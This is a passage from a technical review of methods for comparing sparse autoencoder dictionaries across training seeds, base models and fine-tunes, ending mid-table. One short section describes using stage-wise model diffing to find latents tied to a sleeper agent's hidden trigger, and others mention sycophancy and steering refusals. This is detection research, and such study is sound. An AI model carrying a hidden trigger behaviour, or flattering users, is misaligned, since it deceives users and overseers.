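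Training more dictionaries reduced the share of latents without a counterpart, but slowly. With nine dictionaries of the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many dictionaries one trained, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

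Orphans can be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation separated text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

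How often a latent is active only roughly predicts whether it will recur. The most frequently active latents were shared with all eight other dictionaries, and the rarest were shared with none. Between these extremes, many orphans were active more often than shared latents.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features that the model uses. Their measurements show that one dictionary can't be such a list, but a complete list could still exist, because two incomplete lists of the same features would also disagree.

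### When one latent corresponds to several

One-to-one matching also counts some differences that come only from how the dictionaries divide the same content among latents. Suppose a general latent in the first dictionary splits into three narrow latents in the second, which keep its direction and divide its inputs among them. A latent's energy is its average squared activation, E[h²], and the three narrow latents have 50%, 30% and 20% of the general latent's energy. Suvorikova and colleagues show that each narrow latent's activation similarity with the general latent is the square root of its share.

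| Narrow latent | Share of energy | Activation similarity | One-to-one rule at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.71 | Match |
| Second | 30% | 0.55 | Orphan |
| Third | 20% | 0.45 | Orphan |

The rule gives one match and two unmatched latents, although the three narrow latents together do exactly what the general latent does. The result is also fragile, because if the first share were 48% instead of 50%, its similarity would be 0.69 and the rule would give no match. Using decoder directions would not solve the problem, because all three cosines would be 1 but the general latent could still have only one partner.

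Suvorikova and colleagues propose optimal transport, which lets a latent match several others in different amounts. Each dictionary's energies are first scaled to add up to 1. Let a_j be the scaled energy, or mass, of latent j in the first dictionary, and b_k that of latent k in the second. The cost of assigning mass from j to k is

c_jk = 2 × (1 − activation similarity of j and k)

which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 2 for latents that are never active together. A transport plan is a table of amounts P_jk, none of them negative, in which row j adds up to a_j and column k adds up to b_k. The method chooses the plan that minimises

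Σ P_jk c_jk + ε Σ P_jk log(P_jk / (a_j b_k))

The first sum is the total cost. The second, weighted by a small number ε, spreads the plan out a little, which makes it unique and easy to compute. If every latent had the same mass, ε were zero and the dictionaries were the same size, the method would reduce to Hungarian matching.

The share of latent j's mass that goes to latent k is P_jk / a_j. In the splitting example, these shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, so the group receives 100% of the general latent's mass. The total is 100% because the example contains only these four latents. In a full dictionary, some of the mass could go to other latents. The total cost still reflects the split (it is 0.79 in the example), so a researcher who wants to disregard splitting has to report the group's share instead. The researcher should also choose the group in advance or on separate text, because choosing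 the latents that happened to receive the most mass would inflate the result.

Absorption has a similar effect on the plan. Suppose that a "short" latent in the second dictionary has absorbed 20% of the energy of "starts with S". In an idealised model of this case, with ε close to zero, the plan sends 80% of the first dictionary's "starts with S" latent to the second dictionary's "starts with S" latent and 20% to "short". This interpretation depends on the choice of cost. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an example in which the shares no longer measure absorption when the costs come from causal similarity.

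The shares also depend on the direction of the comparison. In two dictionaries of TinyStories-1M, a very small model that writes children's stories, one latent in each responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's mass. So the second latent covers nearly everything the first does and more, which a one-to-one match would hide.

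### Optimal transport on four small models

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They trained five top-k autoencoders per setting, with different seeds but identical data, and used two dictionary sizes for each of the three larger models. For TinyStories-1M, they also scored the same dictionaries with older methods. The scores below are averages over all ten pairs of dictionaries.

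| Score | Decoder directions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to nearest latent | 0.435 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Average similarity to Hungarian partner | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Latents that meet a threshold of 0.7 | 1% | 29–31% |

Depending on the measure, one could report that these dictionaries share 1% or about 30% of their latents. Neither figure means much without its chance level. The dictionaries have 64 latents in 64 dimensions, where the nearest of 64 random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.29. (The formula above gives 0.36 because it overshoots when there are so few directions.) The measured 0.435 is not far above 0.29. The activation scores also have a high chance level, since 16 of the 64 latents are active on each token, so unrelated latents are often active together. When Suvorikova and colleagues first subtracted each latent's average activation, the average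 score for Hungarian partners fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

In the three larger models, weak latents accounted for a larger share of the disagreement than of the energy. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents by energy and divided them into groups. The top group, with half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the bottom group, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. In GPT-2 small, the top group had only 6 to 11 latents out of 3,072 or 6,144. In the larger models, high-energy latents often responded to punctuation and common function words. An energy-weighted score can therefore look good because a handful of latents agree, even if thousands of more specific ones do not.

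Comparing a dictionary with itself gives a baseline for the method, since every latent's mass should stay where it is. At ε = 0.1, the plan for TinyStories-1M kept almost all of the mass in place, and the plans for GPT-2 small kept 77–81%. For Pythia-160M, only 28–29% stayed in place and the rest went to the wrong latents, so the shares for individual Pythia latents are not reliable at this setting. A smaller ε reduces this blurring but makes the plan more sensitive to errors in the estimated costs.

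The choice of text also matters. In TinyStories-1M, the average cost was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, although the dictionaries were the same. With ten seeds per model, the three larger models showed no clear difference between the topics. A baseline should still use the same text as the comparison between models, because we can't know in advance which models will be sensitive to the choice of text.

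The check should also include several seeds. In the five-seed experiment on TinyStories-1M, the choice of seeds added about twice as much uncertainty to the difference between topics as the choice of documents did. Checking rare features also requires many documents. In a simulation where 1 document in 200 had a large effect on the result, 95% confidence bands contained the true values in only 27.5% of samples of 64 documents, compared with 93.5% of samples of 4,096 documents.

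### Whether better training makes dictionaries agree

One reply to Paulo and Belrose is that their result reflects current autoencoder training, and that better training could improve it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should make consistency a main target when they evaluate autoencoders.

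Paulo and Belrose's own tests give this reply some support. Longer training raised the overlap between seeds. Autoencoders that used ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k autoencoders, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries of this kind had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. But the overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and when more latents were active at once. Since researchers want large dictionaries to capture specific features, they can't simply choose the settings with the highest agreement.

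Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more data directly in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and matched each one with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. The table shows the percentage of latents shared with the reference, using the same two-part rule as Paulo and Belrose.

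| Training data | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of top-k that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Both types improved steadily with more data, but reconstruction quality was close to the reference almost from the start. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle, so low reconstruction error is no evidence that the dictionary is stable enough to compare with one from another model.

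The experiment compares runs with different amounts of data, not different seeds, and the runs may have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. One of these two pairs has a similarity below 0.2, so the shared index may be the only remaining sign of shared starting weights. Shared starting weights could also help explain why, with only 5 million vectors, matching by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, when only 2.2% passed the cosine threshold.

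More data is unlikely to be enough by itself. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the reference dictionary here, and still found only 42% of latents shared, though in a different model. Ghosh and colleagues also prove when a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge to the one trained on all of it. Both runs must have the same objective and enough data to estimate it, and training must come close to the best possible solution, which must be unique apart from the order of the latents. More data improves the estimate, but it can't make the best solution unique or guarantee that training will find it. Paulo and Belrose blame the disagreement between seeds on training runs that settle on different local optima.

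Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work that improved top-k autoencoders by training two at once and forcing them to align. This may well produce better dictionaries, but agreement between those two is not independent evidence that a feature is real. A fair baseline would need a second pair, trained separately from the first.

### Orphans that belong to a stable family

If no one set of directions fits a model's activations best, individual latents may keep changing while the space they span stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of the first 80 features had no special arrangement, while the other 20 all lay in a single plane.

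The 80 ordinary features reappeared almost perfectly in dictionaries trained with different seeds. Each of the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. However, the latents learned in their place occupied more similar subspaces across seeds than chance would explain. Twenty directions crowded into two dimensions overlap heavily, so an autoencoder can describe the same activations with many different sets of latents, and which set it learns depends on the seed.

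This is family-level correspondence without exact identity, within a single model. Under a one-to-one matching rule, most of the 20 features would count as missing from the second dictionary, even though the plane that contains them is still there. The experiment shows that real orphans could arise this way, but it doesn't show that most of them do. Ghosh and colleagues report, in a summary of the same paper's results on trained dictionaries, that unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that recur across seeds. If so, a researcher who finds an orphan should compare its whole group with the other dictionary before deciding the feature is absent.

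### Different sizes and different training data

Researchers comparing published dictionaries may have to use ones that differ in size or training data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that many latents should recur despite these differences. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. Under this and some further conditions, they prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will still learn real atomic features, starting with the most common ones in its training data, if its sparsity is set appropriately.

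They explain the idea with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the combination would be handy, but it would make a tree on its own hard to describe. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful overall, even in a small vocabulary.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of latents matched. As a control, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Usually none of its directions matched across the same datasets, and never more than 15% did.

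The theory also predicts that splitting can reverse. A general latent may disappear when a dictionary grows, because narrower ones replace it, but a still larger dictionary can include both. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. The dictionaries with 65,000 or 131,000 latents were the best at recovering features at every level.

These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, though they look more optimistic. On this theory, dictionaries agree on common features and differ on rare ones, so the shared percentage can fall in larger dictionaries while the number of shared latents rises. The 30% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found to be shared in Llama 3 8B amounts to about 39,000, more than their entire Pythia dictionary contains. But the proof assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and the differences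 between seeds give some reason to doubt this. Embeddings may also behave differently from the token-by-token activations inside a chat model.

### Same token, different effect

All of these tests compare directions or activations. Cho and colleagues tested whether matched latents in one model also have the same effect. They used latents that respond to a single token, which are the easiest to match because the latent for "Monday" in one dictionary has an obvious counterpart in another. They compared Gemma Scope with BatchTopK autoencoders that other researchers trained on the same two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, and found 627 pairs of latents with the same target token.

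They then removed each latent's contribution and measured necessity, which is how far the target token dropped in the model's ranking of next tokens, and anchoring, which is how much the removal changed what one could read about the token from later layers. The BatchTopK latents had larger effects on both. The difference was moderate for anchoring, with an effect size of 0.36 (0 means no consistent difference), and small for necessity, at 0.12, though the necessity difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

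Some of this difference may come from the matching. To count as a latent for "Monday", a latent's direction had to be clearly closer to the model's vector for that token than to any other token's, but the cosine only had to exceed 0.2. Two latents could meet these conditions and still point in quite different directions, so many of the 627 pairs might not pass a threshold of 0.7.

The activation function does not seem to explain the difference. Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, had the weaker effects in the main comparison, but in a separate test on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 142 latents, JumpReLU latents were more necessary than top-k latents. The remaining possible explanations are the training data, dictionary size and other details of the training recipe. When comparing two models, it is safest to train both dictionaries with the same recipe and measure the baseline for causal effects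 as well as for directions.

Cho and colleagues also report a much larger contrast with Llama Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Llama models. After they removed a Llama Scope latent, the target token stayed within twice its previous rank in 96–98% of cases, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. But the Llama Scope dictionaries were all for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, so the contrast mixes the effects of dictionary and model. The model clearly matters, because the Gemma Scope figure rises to 91% on Gemma-3-1B. Separating the two effects would require dictionaries made with both recipes on the same model.

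## Carrying a base model's dictionary into its fine-tunes

A fine-tune inherits its base model's coordinates, so a researcher can run the base model's sparse autoencoder on the fine-tune's activations without training anything new or fitting an alignment map. Each latent has the same encoder weights and decoder direction in both models, so the latents don't need to be matched, and any difference in a latent's activity on a given token comes from the models.

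Applying a base model's dictionary to its fine-tune takes the least compute of any comparison between related models, but it assumes part of what one might want to show. The decoder directions match because they are copied, so the match is no evidence that both models use them. The evidence has to come from how well the dictionary reconstructs the fine-tune's activations and from what each latent responds to.

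### What the transfer test measures

The researcher runs both models on the same text, collects the activation vectors at one layer and passes both sets through the base dictionary. The usual score for reconstruction is

unexplained variance = E[‖a − â‖²] / E[‖a − ā‖²]

where a is an activation vector, â is its reconstruction and ā is the average activation vector. The score is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 if the reconstructions are no closer than the average vector would be. Many papers give variance explained, which is 1 minus this score.

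A second measure is downstream loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the researcher replaces its activations with their reconstructions. This measure gives more weight to errors that affect the output. The researcher can also compare each latent across the two models by correlating its activations on the same tokens.

A dictionary can score perfectly on reconstruction and downstream loss even when its latents respond to completely different text than before. Suppose fine-tuning kept the same set of activation vectors but shuffled which token produces which vector. The unexplained variance would not change, because it is an average over vectors and doesn't depend on the text that produced them. If the reconstruction was perfect before, the downstream loss would not rise either. But a latent that responded to Korean text might now respond to legal citations. Good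 reconstruction is therefore evidence that the fine-tune still uses the same part of activation space, but not that the latents still respond to the same kinds of text.

Reconstruction can also be good when the dictionary lacks a feature that fine-tuning added. If the feature were active on 1% of tokens and accounted for 10% of the variance on those tokens, missing it would lose only about 0.1% of the total variance.

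### Early tests on Gemma and Mistral

A 2024 course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tried this on two pairs of models. One was Gemma-2b and a version fine-tuned on Python code, and the other was Mistral-7B and MetaMath, a version fine-tuned on maths problems. For each pair, the project used one published dictionary for the base model and about 256,000 tokens of that dictionary's training text. The first two rows of the table exclude activation vectors with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

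| Measure | Gemma-2b | Python fine-tune | Mistral-7B | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Rise in loss with reconstructions | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Latents active per token | 54 | 85 | 83 | 90 |

The dictionary largely kept working on Mistral. Its reconstructions were somewhat worse, but they barely increased the damage to the model's predictions, and latents' activations in the base and fine-tuned models had an average correlation of 0.96. The dictionary failed on Gemma, where its squared error was over 11 times the variance of the activations (a variance explained of −10.27). The average correlation was only 0.39, and nearly half the dictionary's latents, which had never been active on the base model's activations, became weakly active on the fine-tuned model's. About 10% of the sampled latents still had a correlation above 0.8,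 but the project's write-up cautions that this could be noise.

The Gemma models are further apart than the Mistral models. The Gemma fine-tune started from the chat version, so two rounds of training separate it from the base. Kissane and colleagues had already found that Gemma-2b's dictionaries fail on the chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's, so the Python training may have had little to do with the failure. The average cosine between the two models' activations was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. This measure might be a quick way to predict whether a dictionary will transfer, but two pairs are too few to test it. The project used only general text, and a maths fine-tune might differ more from its base on maths.

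A carried-over dictionary can produce misleading scores. To compare the latents' effects in the base and fine-tuned models, the project multiplied each decoder direction by each model's unembedding matrix, the last matrix before the logits. The effects had a correlation of 0.95 even for Gemma. But both calculations used the same decoder direction, as a later edit to the write-up explains, so the high correlation shows only that fine-tuning had barely changed the unembedding matrix.

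### Feature drift in six pairs of models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For three layers of each base model, they trained a top-k autoencoder with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, on 2 billion tokens of web text. They then changed the text and the model one at a time.

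| Model | Text | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | Starting point |
| Base | Chats | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Chats | A further 2–3% higher |

Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points. Either way, most of the loss came from changing the text rather than the model. Comparing only the first and third rows would make fine-tuning appear responsible for all of it. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little at either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in the Qwen base models' training data.

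Kissane and colleagues had explained successful transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because on 13–17% of web-text tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. They examined those tokens with two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖a_chat − â_chat‖² / ‖a_chat − a_base‖²

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either

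The first measure averages both squared distances over tokens. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstructions were closer to the chat model's activations than the base model's activations were. The second measure was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that, with 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, in which features stay available but activate in different contexts or with different strengths. On this view, fine-tuning mostly recombines the base model's existing features. They support it with a case study of refusals, in which combinations of base latents that had become active on harmful requests could control whether the chat model refused.

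The pattern resembles redistribution, but it is unclear how much of it comes from fine-tuning. The low overlap applies only to the tokens on which the models differ most, and it has no noise baseline. With a top-k autoencoder, even a small random change to the activations will change which latents near the cutoff are active. Adding random noise to the base activations, matched in size to the difference between the two models' activations, would show how much of this change to expect from noise alone.

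The study also can't rule out new features in the chat model, because a base dictionary can describe that model only in terms of base latents. A new feature would appear as an odd mixture of those latents or as reconstruction error. New features may explain some of the error, since dictionaries trained on the chat models' own activations reconstructed them about 9% better, despite only a quarter of the training data. A dictionary trained on both models at once can give a new feature its own latent.

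### Similar activations, different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows a sharper contrast between stable activations and changing latents. Chopra used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, separately for each of four tasks. Three tasks had 2,000 examples each, and tool calling, in which the model writes structured calls to software, had 50. Chopra then compared the model's activations before and after training, and did the same for the activations of the 262,144 latents in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary.

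| Task | Activation cosine, layer 7 | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Latent cosine, layer 7 | Latent cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that what the model represents changed greatly even though its activations stayed stable. But such numbers can arise in at least two ways, which have opposite implications.

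In the first case, the activation cosine makes the models look too similar. Suppose that a constant component, shared by all tokens, makes up 90% of every activation vector's squared length, and that the part that varies with the text is perpendicular to it. If the varying parts have a cosine of only 0.6 before and after fine-tuning, the whole vectors still have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. An autoencoder can store the constant in its offset c, so the latents would show only the varying part, and the lower number would be more informative.

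In the second case, the latent cosine overstates the difference between the models. Large dictionaries contain latents with nearly parallel directions, for example after feature splitting. If two of them have a cosine of 0.98 and fine-tuning switches a token from one to the other, the activation barely changes, but the latent cosine drops from 1 to 0. The drop would then reflect the dictionary more than the model. Chopra found the same decline in dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, so it doesn't depend on the largest dictionary, but even the smallest has 14 latents per dimension.

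Two more baselines would help tell these apart. One is the cosine between activations for unrelated tokens in a single model, which would reveal any large constant part. The other is the latent cosine after adding random noise to the activations.

Chopra also looked for latents that fine-tuning had switched on or off, which the paper calls flips. Chopra applied principal component analysis to the difference between the activations before and after training, then shifted the original model's activations by one standard deviation along each resulting direction in turn to see which latents flipped. Because this method does not compare the two models token by token, a flip shows only that a latent is sensitive to that direction. In the actual fine-tune, a change along another direction could cancel the flip.

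For the directions that caused unusually many flips, Chopra collected the ten latents that flipped most often and had a language model sort their descriptions into topics. Many had no obvious connection to the task. In layer 22, latents about computer code made up four of the ten collected for sentence inference (40%) and five of the twenty collected for maths (25%). Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. But these samples are small, and we would also need to know how common code latents are in the whole dictionary. If a third of all latents concerned code, these shares would be unremarkable.

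The same counting method also undermines Chopra's conclusion that safety training affects early layers more than late ones. Chopra based this on 30 flipped latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, but collected ten latents per direction, so the counts show only that three directions qualified in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosines in the table show a much larger change in layer 22, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

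### Fine-tuning the dictionary too

A researcher can also use the base dictionary as the starting point for a new one and continue training on the fine-tune's activations, which is called a warm start. Each latent then has an old direction and a new one, and the cosine between them measures how far the latent has rotated. This method can follow a feature whose direction has moved, which a frozen dictionary can't do.

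A latent can rotate because the model changed or because the new training text is different. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, proposed a way to separate these two causes. The method starts with a dictionary S for the base model on ordinary text, then fine-tunes the dictionary in stages, changing only the model or only the text at each stage.

| | Ordinary text | Fine-tuning text |
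|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

The route from S to F through D changes the text first, so any rotation between D and F comes from the change of model. The route through M changes the model first, so rotation between M and F comes from the change of text. The experiment used a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The latents of interest are those that rotate a lot in both final steps, since they respond to both the new model and text that contains the trigger. Many of these related to the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

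The team presented the work as preliminary. The two routes produce two versions of F, and a latent with the same number can respond to different text in each, so anyone describing what a rotated latent does should state which version it comes from.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) applied warm starts to language models that had undergone a larger change, training to answer questions about images. They took published dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B and continued training them on activations from models built on these three as they processed image-and-question pairs. They got the best reconstructions and the least rotation when they trained the dictionary only on text tokens. The activations for image tokens come from a separate vision component and are less like anything in the original language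 model.

They then selected latents that were active on visual questions and whose cosine similarity to their old direction was in the lowest quarter. These made up about 5%, 20% and 13% of the latents in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen dictionaries. The percentages don't estimate how many features the training changed, because some latents would fall in the lowest quarter even if none had moved much.

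All of this assumes that a latent keeps its number, so that latent 500 in the new dictionary descends from latent 500 in the old one. Batra and colleagues checked this by matching latents across the full dictionaries, and they report that the latents had rotated but kept their numbers.

This supports tracking latents by number, but it is weak evidence that the model's features stayed the same. With a warm start, every latent begins at its old direction, and training will leave it nearby as long as that direction still helps to reconstruct the activations. A dictionary that starts from random weights might learn quite different latents, as Paulo and Belrose found even within one model. High agreement between latents with the same number therefore shows that the old dictionary is still one workable description of the new model, but not that an independently trained dictionary would match it.

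Rotation can also overstate the effect of fine-tuning, since a latent may move simply because training continued. A good control is to continue training the dictionary on the base model, with the original text and for the same number of steps. Only rotation beyond what this control produces would count as a sign of fine-tuning. To test for independent agreement, one could also train a dictionary on the fine-tune, starting from random weights, and compare its matches with the same-model baseline. Batra and colleagues trained dictionaries from random weights on images and text together, but their comparison of latents used the text-only version.

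### Supervised and preference training

Different training methods may move the same feature family by different amounts. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two unwanted behaviours, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe). For each model, they trained a simple classifier to select a few dozen MLP neurons that predict the behaviour, then found the low-dimensional subspace in which those neurons' activity mostly varies. Such a subspace is a feature family in the sense used here, though it consists of neurons rather than dictionary latents.

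They represented each neuron by its activation and by its contribution. A neuron's contribution is its share of the MLP's output, measured along the direction of that output, so the shares in a layer add up to 1. A neuron can be highly active and still contribute little if other neurons cancel it. The table shows the mean canonical correlation between the sycophancy subspaces of 23 models from four families.

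| Pair of models | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two models of one family | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Two models of different families | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Any two models, with random neurons | 0.22 | 0.23 |

As expected, a base model and its own fine-tune agree most. Some of that agreement may be unrelated to sycophancy. The random-neuron figure averages over all pairs of models, and random neurons in a base model and its fine-tune would probably agree more than that average because the two models share most of their weights. The gap between related and unrelated models is much wider for activations than for contributions, which suggests that models differ more in how active the relevant neurons are than in what those neurons contribute.

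Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B themselves to make each behaviour more or less common. They compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. They measured how far a subspace had moved by averaging the squared cosines of its principal angles with the original. This average is 1 if the two subspaces coincide.

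The average overlap was 0.94 after DPO, with a mean angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning, with a mean angle of 25 degrees. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not return the subspace to its original position, and for repetition the overlap fell to about 0.60. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry.

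The contrast between the two methods is fairly convincing because both runs started from the same weights and went through the same analysis. But "rewriting" may be too strong a word. Wang and colleagues also measured how well the original subspace separates examples of the behaviour from other examples in the new model, as a ratio to how well the new model's own subspace does. After supervised fine-tuning, this ratio was still between 0.81 and 0.97, so the original subspace remained useful even though the family had rotated. The controlled runs cover only one base model, and DPO is the only preference method among them, so we can't conclude from them that other forms of reward-based training behave the same way.

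### Whether different fine-tunes share structure

Running one base model's dictionary on several of its fine-tunes directly tests whether they reuse the same features. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, did this for six preference-training methods and three starting models. For each starting model, they chose one latent with high average activation and tracked it across the six fine-tunes. Under one method, ORPO, the latent became much less active in the Llama and Qwen models, while other methods affected it less. The effects also varied with the starting model.

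These results deserve little weight. Sinha and colleagues describe dictionaries of 4,096 latents, but the Llama and Qwen latents they follow are numbered 15132 and 6910, too high for dictionaries of that size. They also report that the Qwen latent's median activation fell by 400%, although a latent's activation can't go below zero. The ORPO version of the Llama model had broken down, its score on a chat benchmark falling from 6.33 to 2.12, so changes inside it may reflect general damage.

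Better evidence comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, who studied 18 models on 17 tasks, such as question answering and text classification, and on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. They looked at the change in the whole activation vector instead of individual latents. For an input x, they split the change into two parts:

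a_tuned(x) − a_base(x) = average change + remainder(x)

Gröger and colleagues call the average change the "shared component", meaning that it is shared by all the inputs of one task, not by different fine-tunes. On the 17 tasks, it accounted for 83% of the squared length of the changes. Most of their fine-tunes used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. When they kept only the constant part of what LoRA adds, the models retained 85% of their improvement in accuracy.

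This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly uses features the base model already has, since a constant vector can't compute anything about the input. However, some of the uniformity is automatic. The individual changes had an average cosine of 0.91 with the average change, compared with 0.84 for random LoRA weights. This is probably because activations have a large constant part, so any fixed matrix pushes them all in a similar direction. The constant part of the change is also not always necessary. When Gröger and colleagues removed it and kept the rest, the models retained 61% of their improvement.

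Their comparison of separate training runs is more informative about shared structure. They trained a "shift adapter", which only adds a single learned vector at each layer. It reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 without fine-tuning. For the same task and model, the shift adapter's vectors and LoRA's average change had a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights. The two methods, trained independently, therefore push the model in related directions, but these are about 50 degrees apart and so far from identical.

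Shift adapters trained for the same behaviour with different random seeds were even easier to combine. When Gröger and colleagues interpolated linearly between two of them, the model typically kept 99% of its improvement even at the worst point.

Fine-tunes for different behaviours were less interchangeable. In general, Gröger and colleagues could rotate a trained vector by up to 34 degrees before it lost more than a tenth of its effect. When they rotated the vector for one trait towards the vector for another, the limit was only 13 degrees. One explanation is that most directions in activation space do little, while the other trait's vector pushes the model towards a competing behaviour. Two fine-tunes of one base may therefore use the same features but need different, quite specific combinations of them.

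## Training one dictionary on a base model and its fine-tune

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from both models at once, so unlike a base model's dictionary, it can have a latent for a feature that fine-tuning added. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They used it to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare two models (model diffing).

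### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs both models on the same text and records a pair of activation vectors for each token, a_base and a_chat, from the same layer. (The fine-tune in this example is a chat model.) The encoder reads both vectors and gives each latent one activation:

f = ReLU(w_base · a_base + w_chat · a_chat + b)

Here w_base and w_chat are the latent's encoder weights for the two models, and b is an offset. Each latent also has two decoder directions, so the reconstructions share their activations but not their directions:

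â_base = Σ f d_base + c_base

â_chat = Σ f d_chat + c_chat

The sums run over all latents. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_chat − â_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

In an ordinary autoencoder the decoder directions usually have length one, but here their lengths carry information. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, the penalty shrinks its d_base towards zero.

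The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, which encourages latents that belong to only one model, because even a small second direction raises the penalty noticeably. Suppose d_chat has length 1 and d_base has length 0.1. The penalty on the latent is then 10% higher than it would be with no base direction. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated, √(1² + 0.1²), the increase would be only 0.5%.

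### Sorting latents by decoder norm

Researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

It is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 1 if the base direction has zero length, and 0.5 if they are equally long. The table shows the bands used in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

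| Relative norm | Label | What it means for the lengths |
|---|---|---|
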